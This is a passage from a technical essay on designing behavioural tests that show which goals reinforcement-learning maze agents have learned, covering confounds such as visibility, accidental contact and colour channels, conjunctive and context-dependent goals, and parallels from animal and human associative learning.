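| One gem | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three gems | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Five gems | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two gems and one star | 2 | 0 | 1 |
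| Three gems and two stars | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Three stars | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three agents prefer three gems to one gem and to three stars, so the original test could not separate them. Five gems expose the collector, and the mixed groups separate the other two. (A network may also miscount a mixed group because it attaches the gem shape to the wrong objects, which is a failure of perception.)

The collector's value can rise by less with each added gem. With γ = 0.95 and 5 steps between one gem and the next, five gems are worth only 3.2 times as much as one, because later gems are discounted more. But the value never falls when the tester adds a gem, whereas a goal of exactly three gems requires the value to peak at three and be lower at four.

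Experiments on animals have found both patterns. In *Archerfish number discrimination* (2022), Potrich, Zanon and colleagues trained four archerfish to choose three dots over two, then offered them three dots against either four or six. The fish chose the larger, unfamiliar number 70% of the time, so they had apparently learned to prefer more dots. In *Honeybees use absolute rather than relative numerosity in number discrimination* (2019), Bortot, Agrillo and colleagues found that bees preferred the number they had been trained to choose. Bees trained to choose three items over two went on to prefer three over four, and bees trained to choose three over four preferred three over two. Rewarding three over two was equally compatible with learning "more" and learning "three", just as rewarding a yellow object in a corner is compatible with several goals.

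Adding gems also increases the number of pixels they cover, usually brings the nearest one closer, and makes the agent more likely to run into one by accident. Potrich and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by varying the size and spacing of the dots. They could not equalize everything at once, so they matched the two groups' total area on some trials and their total perimeter on others, and checked that the fish did about equally well under each control. These controls mattered because archerfish in an earlier experiment, which had not trained them on number, tended to choose a group with fewer dots when it had the larger area. With simulated gems, the tester can compare three small gems with one large gem that covers the same number of pixels, and place the nearest gem at the same distance in each scene.

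### Visibility

An object can affect an agent's choices only if it appears in the network's input. Suppose the agent in the constructed example seeks only yellow, and its input image is so coarse that the test object appears in every corner but in only one in six of the other positions. When the object appears in the image, the agent reaches it 90% of the time if it is yellow and 30% if it is red. When it doesn't appear, the agent reaches it by chance 24% of the time, whatever its colour. The arithmetic is the same as for the agent that sought yellow only between two walls, so the rates again match the table, but this agent's goal never changes.

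Objects did vanish in this way in the maze test where Langosco and colleagues' agent, trained on a yellow diagonal line, usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. The researchers placed the training line at random so that its position could not serve as a cue, and they excluded test runs in which the agent could reach the gem only by going through the red line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to reproduce this result with the same code and settings, and looked at the images the network received. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64 × 64. In the largest mazes, each square is then only 2 or 3 pixels wide, and an object may be a single coloured pixel. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared entirely in about half and the gem in about a fifth.

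So in many runs the agent "preferred" the gem to something that was not in its input, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the original evidence relatively weak for this reason. The same images would distort a crossed test of colour and shape. If yellow raises the reach rate by 60 points whenever an object is visible, the average increase is 48 points for gems, which are visible 80% of the time, and 30 points for lines, which are visible half the time. The interaction contrast is then 0.18, even though the agent is indifferent to shape.

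As a control, the tester can examine each image after shrinking. If a scene produces the same pixels with the object as without it, the network can't respond to the object, and the tester should drop the scene or redraw it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the lines and gems in pure colours, because the original yellow gem and yellow line were slightly different shades and the red line contained a few yellow pixels. They also kept every maze at 5 × 5 squares so the shapes stayed visible. Training an agent now took 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, which let them train over 1,000 agents and run more than 10 million test episodes.

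Their first agent still chose the yellow gem over the red line in the new maze, so vanishing lines were not the only reason for the result, although they had weakened the original evidence.

Visibility can also vary by degree. The walls in Brown and Young's mazes were black, and black was the weakest feature. Agents whose training goal was black tended to keep pursuing its shape rather than its colour.

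### Accidental contact

Even when both objects are clearly visible, an agent may step on one of them on its way to the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often this happens by putting a yellow line and an invisible object in the maze. The agent stepped on the invisible object on its way to the line in about 20% of episodes, so they treated a choice rate of 80%, rather than 100%, as a full preference. The estimate for a coin-blind agent in CoinRun served the same purpose. Without such a baseline, a tester could mistake a 20% reach rate for weak interest in an object the agent is ignoring.

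Accidental contact creates an interaction when it is more common in some positions than in others. Routes to another object pass through the middle of a maze more often than through a corner. Suppose an agent sets out for a yellow test object in 90% of episodes and for a red one in 30%, regardless of position. If it never reaches the test object by accident in the corner, its reach rates there are 90% and 30%. If elsewhere it runs into the test object on 20% of its trips to the comparison object, its reach rates there are 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.92 for yellow and 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44 for red. The gap between yellow and red is therefore 60 percentage points in the corner and 48 elsewhere, although the agent's choices are the same in both.

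One solution is to place the objects so that neither lies on the shortest route to the other. Removing dead ends, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did, prevents the worst cases, in which one object blocks the only way to the other. The tester can also correct the rates afterwards. If r is the reach rate and c is the rate of contact with an invisible object in the same place, the agent set out for the object in (r − c)/(1 − c) of episodes. With c = 0.20, this corrects the rates of 0.92 and 0.44 to 0.90 and 0.30. The tester has to measure c separately for each position, because applying the average of 10% everywhere would not remove the interaction.

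### Colour channels

The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A pure yellow object has high values in the red and green channels and zero in the blue, so the tester's single feature, yellow, involves more than one channel of the input. An agent that earned its reward from yellow lines may have learned to find them through the red channel, the green channel or both.

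Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the training seed, the random number that sets a network's starting weights and its training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels. With a yellow gem and a red line in the maze, most agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference. When they made the line green, many agents went for the line and others for the gem, and most navigated as well as before. So the same training procedure produced some agents that seemed to follow colour and others that seemed to follow shape.

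Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this mainly to the channels. On a black background, a red line is absent from the green channel, so an agent that relies on that channel can only pursue the gem. In the same channel, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training. A tester who thinks in terms of colour and shape would find that this agent pursues green lines but not red ones, and would report an interaction.

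The background matters too. The original mazes have textured floors whose colours are uneven across the three channels. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents with plain black floors, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. So if corners have a different floor from the rest of the maze, an agent that relies on one channel could show an interaction between colour and position.

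Ramanauskas and Şimşek also tested this explanation directly. Agents that choose a green line over a red one are presumably relying on the green channel, so they should also choose a yellow gem over a red line. Across the 100 agents with black floors, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R²). This is good evidence that the channels matter, but the researchers had expected a closer fit.

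A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that looked only for brightness there would choose between them at random. Agents that prefer the line must also be responding to something else, probably its shape.

The result of a further experiment is harder to explain. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black floor, so only the red channel carried information about the line, and then had them choose between a yellow line and a red gem. In the red channel, the yellow line is identical to the line from training. Agents that had learned the line's shape in that channel should have chosen the yellow line, and agents that had learned only brightness should have had no preference. Instead, about half the agents pursued the line and half the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek do not explain this. In other tests, agents trained this way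 seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they treated them as walls, so the green in the yellow line may have deterred some agents.

Agent 8894, named after its training seed, does not fit the channel explanation either. It trained on a yellow line with black floors, and it preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem. An agent that relied on the green channel alone would have preferred the gem to the red line, because yellow combines red and green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent had learned both features and gave shape more weight. Additive values can produce this order. If being a line is worth 2, green 1 and red 0.5, then the green line is worth 3, the red line 2.5 and the yellow gem 1.5. The agent's behaviour is unusual for this training procedure, but it gives no reason to suspect a conjunctive goal.

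In later work by Brown and Young, agents relied on shape more than colour. Red, green and blue objects in their mazes each used a single channel, and each square measured 16 × 16 pixels, which leaves much more room for a shape than the few pixels in the original test. This may explain part of the difference in results, though the two groups also used different networks.

A tester can check for channel effects by crossing the red and green channels, using objects that are bright in both (yellow), in red alone, in green alone, or in neither (black). The black object is invisible on a black floor, so the rate at which the agent touches it also measures accidental contact. If the agent relies only on green, it will treat yellow and green objects alike, and red objects like black ones. The tester can then repeat the four colours in each position, on the same floor, to see whether position changes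 the agent's response to a channel it uses.

The tester should run this check on several training seeds and calculate the contrast for each agent separately. If half the agents always choose the green line and half always choose the gem, the average is 50%, the same as if every agent were indifferent. Rare kinds of agent can also be easy to miss. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one, Agent 439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

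## Conjunctive goals

An agent has a conjunctive goal if two features together are worth more to it than the sum of what each is worth alone. For an agent trained to reach a yellow line, the value of an object can be written as

V = a·colour + b·shape + c·(colour × shape),

where colour is 1 for a yellow object and 0 for any other, and shape is 1 for a line and 0 for anything else. A yellow line is then worth a + b + c, a yellow gem a, a red line b, and a red gem 0. The interaction contrast in value is (a + b + c) − a − b + 0 = c. With additive values c is zero, and with a conjunctive goal it is positive. The second feature can just as well be position.

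The goal is strict if a and b are both zero, so that an object with only one feature is worth no more than an object with neither. If a and b are also positive, each feature has some value alone, and the two together are worth more than the sum of their separate values. If log-odds were the right measure of value for the constructed table, yellow would add 0.48, the corner 0.25 and the combination another 2.56, so the goal would be close to strict.

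The formula's coefficients depend on scoring the features as 0 and 1. Designers of paired comparisons often use −1 and +1 instead, which turns a strict goal worth 1 into ¼ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂. The coefficient for colour is then positive, even though yellow by itself has no value to this agent.

### When training calls for the pair

If a yellow line is the only object to reach in the maze, either colour or shape is enough to identify it. Adding a distractor, an object that earns no reward, changes little if it is always a red gem, because either feature still identifies the line. If the distractor is always a yellow gem, shape is enough, and if it is always a red line, colour is enough. Colour alone and shape alone both fail on some levels only when training includes both yellow gems and red lines.

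Even when every distractor shares one feature with the target, an agent can pick out the target using additive values. If yellow is worth 1 and being a line is worth 1, the yellow line scores 2 and each distractor scores 1, so the agent always picks the line. If touching a distractor reduces reward, the agent must also turn down partial matches when nothing better is in view. It can do this with a baseline of −1.5, which makes the yellow line worth +0.5 and each partial match −0.5. Partial-match distractors therefore make a conjunctive goal more likely, but not necessary.

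An agent needs c only if it has to predict the size of the reward. If the yellow line gives a reward of 10 and every other object gives −3, the exact solution has a = b = 0 and c = 13. Training pushes the critic network, which estimates future reward, toward this solution, but the policy only has to choose the right object.

*Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement* (Lin, Azaman and colleagues, 2023) used those same rewards. Each episode gave the agent a two-word instruction, such as "red sphere", in a room with the target and three other objects. There were five colours and five shapes, and the agents trained on 20 of the 25 combinations. Three agents needed about 67,000 episodes on average to master these 20, and about 95,000 to master the five they never trained on.

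The agents' success on new combinations shows that they took both words into account. They could have succeeded by adding a point for matching the colour word and a point for matching the shape word. Their success doesn't show a bonus for the pair, because they had no chance to learn one for black spheres, for example.

Lin and colleagues got a more suggestive result when they gave these agents one-word instructions. The agents' average reward on familiar combinations was 0.4, compared with 8.7 for agents that had first trained on single words. Perhaps training on pairs had left the agents unable to pursue one feature alone. But one-word instructions were also a new kind of input, which could have lowered their reward whatever their goal was.

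### Elemental and configural learning

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether animals learn about the parts of a stimulus or about the whole. The best-known elemental theory, published by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner in 1972, gives each part its own associative strength. After each trial, the strength of every part that was present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − V_total),

where λ is the most strength that the outcome can support, V_total is the summed strength of all the parts present, and α and β set the speed of learning. The strength of a compound is simply the sum of its parts, V_AB = V_A + V_B, as the review *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* explains. In John Pearce's configural theory, by contrast, the whole pattern acquires the strength, and a new pattern borrows some of it according to how similar it is.

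The two theories predict different contrasts for an agent trained only on a yellow line. Under Rescorla and Wagner's rule, yellow and line each acquire a value of λ/2 if they are equally noticeable. A yellow gem and a red line are each worth λ/2 and a yellow line is worth λ, so the contrast is zero. Pearce measures the similarity of two patterns by multiplying the fraction of each that they share. A yellow gem and a yellow line share one of two features, so their similarity is ½ × ½ = ¼. Each partial match is therefore worth λ/4, and the contrast is λ − λ/4 − λ/4 + 0 = λ/2.

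A configural learner would value the pair of features more than the sum of their separate values, even though its training never required that. The argument that learning a conjunctive goal requires partial-match distractors in training therefore depends on the learner being elemental.

Negative patterning is the classic problem for a purely additive learner. The experimenter rewards A alone and B alone but not the two together. An additive learner gives A and B a strength of λ each, so it predicts 2λ for the compound, but the correct value is 0. A threshold can't fix this, because B has to raise responding when it appears alone and lower it when it joins A, and no rescaling can remove such a crossover.

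*Stimulus similarity affects patterning discrimination learning* (George, 2018) explains how each theory accounts for negative patterning. Rescorla and Wagner added an extra cue that is present only when A and B occur together. The strengths of A, B and this cue, which are a, b and c in the formula for V, settle at λ, λ and −2λ. In Pearce's theory, the strengths of the patterns A, B and AB settle at 2λ, 2λ and −2λ. A alone half-activates the AB pattern, giving 2λ − λ = λ, while the compound half-activates both A and B, giving −2λ + λ + λ = 0.

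People and many other animals can learn negative patterning. Kuklovsky, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2026, *Visual learning performance in free-flying honey bees*) gave the task to 30 bees. Bees that did better at telling two colours apart also tended to do better at negative patterning (rank correlation 0.61).

The evidence for the two theories is mixed. Pearce's theory predicts that adding the same extra stimulus to every trial makes negative patterning harder, because the patterns become more alike, while Rescorla and Wagner's predicts that it makes the task easier. George reports that the extra stimulus slowed learning in pigeons and sped it up in rabbits. In his own experiments on people, the results fitted a version of Pearce's theory when the parts of a pattern looked different, and elemental theories when they looked similar. A tester therefore can't assume that a neural network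 learns in one way or the other.

Positive patterning, in which only the compound earns a reward, is closer to training a conjunctive goal. Animals often learn it faster than negative patterning, perhaps because they can solve it by adding the strengths of the two features and responding only when the sum passes a threshold.

Negative patterning also gives the tester a control. An agent could be trained on mazes that reward yellow gems and red lines but penalize yellow lines and red gems. If it learns the task, its c must be negative. If a crossed test finds no interaction in this agent, the test is not worth running on other agents.

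### How additive trained maze agents are

Brown and Young's 298 maze agents provide the most direct evidence on how a trained network combines features. Each agent trained in one or two stages of 3 million steps. Each stage had one rewarded object and at most one kind of distractor. The rewarded object was black, red or blue and had one of four shapes. The agent received 1 for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. The 24 test objects also included green ones and two shapes that had never earned a reward.

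The preferences were quite consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the probability of the agent choosing one object over another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. The scores then correctly predicted which object the agent would prefer in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training had not required this consistency, since no agent had ever chosen between two unrewarded objects.

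An agent with a strict conjunctive goal would also have a stable score for each object, with one score high and the other 23 low, so consistency is not evidence of additivity. To see how the scores are made up, we have to compare two ways of fitting them. The first gives each agent ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and adds the two that apply to an object to get its value. The second gives each agent 24 numbers, one for each object. These correspond to "feature learning" and "object learning" in the biology paper *Flexible learning in complex worlds*.

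Brown and Young measured the fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the observed share of each outcome and q is the predicted share. They averaged this loss, which is zero for a perfect prediction, over agents and pairs.

| Prediction | Fitted numbers, all agents | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome equally likely | 0 | 0.3679 |
| Additive feature values | 2,980 | 0.1247 |
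| A separate value for each object | 7,152 | 0.0921 |

Any model that uses the logistic rule can improve on random prediction by at most 0.3679 − 0.0921 = 0.2758. With additive values, the improvement is 0.3679 − 0.1247 = 0.2432, which is 88% of that maximum.

Several things besides conjunctive goals could contribute to the other 12%. One is the object fit's extra parameters, which could lower its loss but not raise it, because both fits were scored on the same data they were fitted to. This effect is probably small. One of the ten feature parameters is redundant, because adding a constant to every colour and subtracting it from every shape changes nothing, so the object fit has 24 − 9 = 15 extra parameters per agent. Each agent's results contain two free proportions for each of 276 pairs, or 552 in total, which leaves 528 after subtracting the object fit's 24 parameters. If the 15 extra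 parameters only absorbed their share of the remaining misfit, they would lower the loss by roughly 0.0921 × 15/528 = 0.003, whereas the actual gap is 0.033.

So most of the gap is probably a real departure from additivity. But a conjunctive goal for one object would need only one of the 15 extra numbers, and together they can fit any interaction between colour and shape, whatever its cause. For example, the shape of a black object may matter less because it is hard to make out against black walls. A choice curve that isn't quite logistic would also produce removable interactions. The 12% is therefore at most a rough upper limit on how much of the overall pattern conjunctive goals explain.

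The same average can also hide a conjunctive goal. For an agent trained on one rewarded object, that object appears in only 23 of the 276 pairs, so even a large bonus for it would barely change the loss.

The high share for additive values is unsurprising given how the agents trained. Each stage had one rewarded object and at most one kind of distractor, so a single feature was always enough to tell them apart. If the goal was a red cross and the distractor a red ring, the agent could follow shape alone. Touching the distractor had no penalty beyond the steps it took to get there. Agents trained with both kinds of partial match in the same stage might look quite different.

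In another of Brown and Young's results, agents that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than agents that trained on the red cross alone. Rescorla and Wagner's elemental rule and Pearce's theory both predict changes in these directions, so only the size of the effect could tell the theories apart. Under Rescorla and Wagner's rule, red already has λ/2 after the first stage, so red and cross share only the other λ/2, and cross ends up with λ/4 instead of λ/2. Under Pearce's theory, the red cross starts with λ/4 from its similarity to the red diamond, so its own pattern gains only 3λ/4, and other crosses get less value from it.

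Brown and Young also tried to predict preferences from an agent's training history alone. Their main model, which has additive values, reached a loss of 0.1513. A quadratic version, with an extra term for each product of two features, did worse, at 0.1605. This result is not clear evidence against conjunctive goals, because the quadratic version also leaves out the main model's cross-effects to limit the number of parameters. With these effects, training on one feature can change the value of another. Training on crosses, for instance, lowers the value of rings.

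The fair comparison is with an additive model that also leaves them out, which had a loss of 0.1765. The product terms therefore helped, and they also did so on held-out training histories, where the loss was 0.1637 with products and 0.1786 without. The benefit mostly disappeared when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The loss was then 0.0856 with products and 0.0823 without, although the model with products identified the preferred object slightly more often. The products seem mainly to have helped predict when agents would ignore both objects. A partly conjunctive goal could explain this, because an agent with such a goal would often ignore partial matches.

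### Whether single-feature goals are easier to learn

When training allows either kind of goal, the agent may well end up with the one that is easier to learn. For people, that seems to be a goal about one feature. In the second experiment of *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025), participants learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of six images. A correct press produced a figure that counted as a goal on that trial. The figures varied in shape, colour and fill. Participants could tell goals from other figures by one feature, such as being filled in, in some blocks, but needed all three features in others.

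The 51 participants learned the keys better when one feature was enough than when they needed three (t(50) = 3.31, p = 0.002). Goal figures appeared equally often in both kinds of block, so repetition can't explain the difference. But a three-feature rule is much more complicated than "yellow and a line", so the result may overstate how much a simple two-feature goal impairs learning.

Ryan-Lortie, Pelletier and colleagues (2023), in *Gaze differences in configural and elemental evaluation during multi-attribute decision-making*, taught 39 people the prices of made-up objects with two distinctive parts. People learned 91% of the training sets in one block when an object's price was the sum of its parts' prices, but only 67% when each combination of parts had its own price. The comparison was not quite even, because the training for part prices highlighted the relevant part.

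The agents trained by Lin and colleagues showed the opposite, needing 168,000 episodes to learn to follow one-word instructions and only 67,000 for two-word ones. The researchers suggest that an agent told only "black" has to learn to ignore shape, while "black cube" specifies both features. An agent whose target is always a yellow line doesn't face that difficulty, because it never has to ignore either feature during training. The human results are therefore at best a weak reason to expect single-feature goals in maze agents.

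### Offering the full match against each partial match

Langosco and colleagues introduced a maze test in which an agent chooses between a yellow gem and a red line, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated it on many more agents. The difference in value between the two objects is a − b, so the test gives no information about c.

A choice depends on c only if one of the options is the yellow line, the object from training. A yellow line against a yellow gem gives a difference of b + c, and a yellow line against a red line gives a + c. These two choices can't isolate c, since a strong preference for the yellow line over the yellow gem might come from b alone. The tester also needs to offer a red line against a red gem, which measures b, and a yellow gem against a red gem, which measures a.

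Three imaginary agents show how this works. For each of them the yellow line is worth 3 more than the red gem, and they all choose by the logistic rule. The strict agent has c = 3 and no value for either feature alone, the bonus agent has a = b = c = 1, and the additive agent has a = b = 1.5. These are the shares of choices that go to the first object:

| Choice | Strict | Bonus | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
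| Yellow gem or red line | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Yellow line or yellow gem | 95% | 88% | 82% |
| Red line or red gem | 50% | 73% | 82% |

The original test gives the same result for all three agents. The second choice separates them slightly, but a tester with only that row could easily mistake the additive agent for one with a conjunctive goal. In log-odds, subtracting the third row from the second gives (b + c) − b = c, which is 3, 1 and 0 for the three agents. The tester should check that the subtraction gives the same answer when colour and shape are swapped. If it doesn't, the logistic rule or the assumption that each object has one stable value is wrong.

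The tester first has to correct the rates for accidental contact, because a ceiling near 80%, like the one in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, would make the table's 95% and 88% hard to tell apart.

### Using three or more levels of each feature

With two colours and two shapes, c is a single number that depends on all four objects, so the tester can't say which of the objects is the unusual one. An agent might have a bonus for the yellow line, but it might instead have a particular dislike of yellow gems. Adding a third colour and a third shape makes these cases look different:

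| Object | Bonus for yellow lines | Dislike of yellow gems | Dislike of red lines | Bonus for red gems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Yellow gem | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red gem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow ring | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue line | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Blue ring | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

All four agents value the original objects identically and have a contrast of 2. The agent in the second column actually values yellow at 3 and lines at 1, but subtracts 2 for yellow gems. The yellow ring reveals this because it is yellow but not a gem, so it avoids the penalty. Only the first agent has a conjunctive goal for the object it trained on.

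An agent is quite likely to dislike a particular partial match if it met that object as a distractor in training. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect this, based on kernel models, which keep a fixed measure of similarity between inputs and learn only how to weight their training examples. If that measure depends only on which features two inputs share, the model's response to a combination it has trained on is f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂, with one term for each feature and one for the pair. Its response to a new combination is just f₁ + f₂. A distractor, like the rewarded object, can therefore acquire its own pair term. Real agents also change how they represent their inputs during training, so the theorem is only a guide. But it suggests that the tester should include partial matches that never appeared in training, such as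 the yellow ring and the blue line.

Larger grids give stronger checks. Brown and Young's grid of four colours and six shapes contains 90 two-by-two tables, and any given object appears in 15 of them. If an agent's only departure from additivity is a bonus for its rewarded object, the contrast in value should equal c in the 15 tables that include that object and zero in the other 75. The contrasts stay the same even if the network assigns more value to some of the unrewarded colours or shapes than to others, because that shifts a whole row or column of the grid and cancels out.

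A single object can stand out for reasons other than a conjunctive goal, such as the shape of the choice curve or, if the second feature is position, something else about the place. The tester can check for the curve's effect by varying the comparison object and for the place's effect by using a different maze.

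## Context-dependent goals

Testing in a different maze may show that the corner matters only because it meets some condition, such as having walls on two sides. The agent then has a context-dependent goal, meaning that some condition of the situation determines which feature it values, if any.

### Switches and on-off gates

An agent whose goal depends on the room might seek yellow objects in the left room and red ones in the right. If the favoured object is worth 1 and the other 0, the interaction contrast in value is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Both main effects are zero, so a tester who averaged over the rooms would conclude that the agent ignores colour. This is a full crossover, because the effect of each feature reverses when the other changes.

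An on-off gate is harder to recognise. Suppose the agent values yellow near the corner and nothing anywhere else. Yellow in the corner is then worth 1 and the other three cells 0, exactly as with a strict conjunctive goal. The general formula for an object's value shows why:

V = a·colour + b·position + c·(colour × position) = b·position + (a + c·position)·colour.

The bracketed term is the value of yellow, which is a outside the corner and a + c inside it. In the log-odds of the constructed table, yellow is worth about 0.5 outside the corner and 3.0 inside. We can describe the same four numbers as showing that the agent has a bonus for yellow in the corner, or that it has a liking for yellow that is six times as strong in the corner. If we factor out position instead, we can also describe them as a liking for corners that increases from about 0.3 to 2.8 when yellow is present.

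The switch can also be described as two conjunctive goals, one for yellow objects in the left room and one for red objects in the right room. So even a crossover doesn't prove that the agent has a switch.

### When the two descriptions are equivalent

Suppose the agent's choices depend only on a value for each object, and the gating condition is a property of the object, such as its position. In the gated description, an object's value is g(position) × v(colour), where g is how far the gate is open. In the conjunctive description, its value is w(colour, position), with a separate number for each combination. If w equals g × v for every combination, each object has the same value in both descriptions, so the agent makes the same choices in every scene. Any conjunctive description can also be rewritten as a gated one, provided the gate can select a different list of colour values for each position.

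The argument fails if the condition belongs to something other than the object. "Near the corner" might refer to the object's position or to the agent's. An agent that walks to an object in the corner ends up near the corner itself, so ordinary test scenes tend to confuse the two. The tester can separate them by choosing where the agent starts:

| Scene | Gate set by the agent's position | Gate set by the object's position | Conjunctive goal |
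|---|---|---|---|
| Agent starts near the corner, yellow object is outside it | Seeks yellow | Ignores yellow | Ignores yellow |
| Agent starts far away, yellow object is in the corner | Ignores yellow | Seeks yellow | Seeks yellow |

The last two columns are identical, as the argument requires.

If the condition can't be moved off the object, the tester can still apply it to other targets. Suppose that in the corner a yellow object is worth 4, an orange one 2 and a red one 0. An agent with a gate that cuts values to a quarter outside the corner values them at 1, 0.5 and 0 there. An agent that instead has a bonus of 3 only for yellow objects in the corner values them at 1, 2 and 0 outside it. Both agents value yellow and red the same and have a contrast of 3, so only the orange object distinguishes them. The second agent could still be described as having a gate that acts only on yellow,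 but that gate would be equivalent to the bonus.

The third test is to change the condition mid-episode. While the agent is heading for a yellow object in the corner, the tester moves the object to a square outside the corner that is equally far away. An agent that checked the condition only at the start should follow the object, but one with a conjunctive goal has no reason to. If the agent stops pursuing the object, the result fits both a conjunctive goal and a gated one, because a gate can also close as soon as the condition fails. If it continues to the empty corner, it was probably navigating from memory.

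If a goal is what behaviour tends to bring about, no difference in the agent's goal remains when none of these changes is possible. Networks could still differ internally. One might compute whether the gate is open and then use the result to set its response to colour, while another responds directly to the combination of features. This difference would affect behaviour only if the agent met new targets or were trained further, and those are further tests. Until someone can run them, the tester may as well use the shorter description, which is "seeks yellow objects in corners" for one colour and one place, and the gate description for ten colours that all depend on one signal.

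### Occasion setting

Psychologists who study animal learning have worked on this problem since the 1980s. Suppose a rat gets food after a tone if a light came first, but not after the tone alone. *Occasion Setting* (Fraser and Holland, 2019) describes three ways to solve this task. The rat may associate the light with food. It may treat the light and tone together as one stimulus, as configural theory proposes. Or it may associate the tone with food and use the light to tell when that association holds. In this third case, the light is an occasion setter, the equivalent of a gate.

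Rats' movements show which cue they are responding to. They rear up and then stand still with their heads in the food cup when a light predicts food, but startle and make short jerks of the head when a tone does. In experiments where the light and tone came on together, rats reared, as they do for a light alone. In experiments where the light came before the tone, they jerked their heads during the tone, but not when the tone came without the light, so they were responding to the tone and the light determined whether they did.

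The extinction test checks this in another way. After training, the experimenter presents the light alone many times without food. A rat that has simply associated the light with food should then respond less to the light and tone together. Fraser and Holland report that responding did fall after training with simultaneous cues. After training with the cues in sequence, the light kept its control over the response to the tone in both rats and pigeons, although some other experiments did not find this.

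Presenting the cues in sequence therefore favours occasion setting, and an empty gap between them usually strengthens it. But rats also used a light as an occasion setter when it came on at the same time as a very loud tone, and pigeons learned occasion setting whether the cues came in sequence or together. Places can also act as occasion setters, so rooms and corners are natural candidates for gates.

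A single cue can have its own value and also gate the response to another cue. In one experiment that Fraser and Holland describe, each of two cues predicted food by itself, but also signalled that a third cue would not bring food. When the two cues were presented together, rats responded more to the pair than to either cue alone, but responded less to the third cue than they did after either one alone. Both the cues' values and their gating effects added up, with opposite effects on responding.

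In a transfer test, the experimenter presents the light before a different sound that the rat has separately learned to associate with food. If the light itself predicts food, it should increase responding to any such sound, but if it is an occasion setter, it should have little effect. Holland (1999), in *Intertrial interval effects in Pavlovian serial feature positive discriminations*, trained 16 rats with a light, a 15-second gap and then a sound. With eight minutes between trials, the light raised food-directed behaviour during the original sound by 56.2 percentage points and during the other sound by only 3.1. With one minute, the figures were 35.4 and 18.8. The spacing of trials alone changed how the rats solved the task, so a tester can't assume that an agent will learn a gate just because the task was designed with one.

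An occasion setter trained with one sound usually transfers much better to a second sound if that sound has been the target of another occasion setter. It may have little effect on a target that has never had an occasion setter.

### Transfer experiments in rats and people

Bonardi, Bartle and Jennings (2012), in *US specificity of occasion setting*, asked whether a gate also depends on the outcome it signals. Their rats learned that one light meant sucrose would follow one sound, and another light meant oil would follow another sound. None of these lights or sounds was followed by sucrose or oil when presented alone. The rats also learned, without any lights, that a third sound was followed by sucrose and a fourth by oil. The test paired the lights with these last two sounds. If a light strengthens the link between a sound and a particular outcome, it should work better with a sound that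 predicts the same outcome. Standard configural theory predicts no difference, because a compound of light and sound contains no record of what followed it.

In the first two tests, 16 rats showed no difference. The researchers decided there had been too few test trials, and they left the training trials out of a third test. The rats then responded more when the outcomes matched (p = 0.023). A positive result on the third attempt is weak evidence by itself, but another 16 rats, with the roles of the stimuli swapped, showed the same effect (p = 0.034).

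As a control, Bonardi, Bartle and Jennings used other visual cues that had predicted sucrose or oil after a delay but had never served as occasion setters. When these cues replaced the lights trained as occasion setters, it made no difference whether the outcomes matched. For the occasion setters, the ratio of responding on matched to mismatched trials was 1.25 in the first half of the test and 1.67 in the second. For the controls, it was 1.05 and 1.01, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.027).

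Zbozinek, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Ambiguity drives higher-order Pavlovian learning*, tested people on a rule in which one cue controls whether a second cue changes what a third predicts. In each trial, participants met a landscape, a sound and a shape in sequence, or only some of these, and rated how strongly they expected a 12-cent bonus. In the first experiment, with 58 people, a certain shape led to the bonus only if it followed a certain sound and a certain landscape had not come first.

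In the critical test, this landscape came before a second pair of sound and shape, which had always paid. The landscape had a limited effect, and ratings stayed closer to those for the second pair alone than to those for the original unpaid sequence (p = 0.005). The researchers then taught participants that a different landscape cancelled the bonus for the second pair. When they repeated the test, the first landscape lowered expectations more than before (p < 0.001). In a second experiment, with 67 people, they reversed which sequences paid and found the corresponding effect in the opposite direction.

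Because this design tests the same three cues twice, a change between the tests can't come from how similar the cues look or sound. It could come from people learning that the two landscapes play the same role, which would be a less direct form of transfer between gates. Two other predictions failed in the second experiment. Two sounds that had cancelled the bonus for certain shapes should have had little effect on a picture that always brought a reward, but the ratings fell about halfway between the two trained cases.

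### The configural reply

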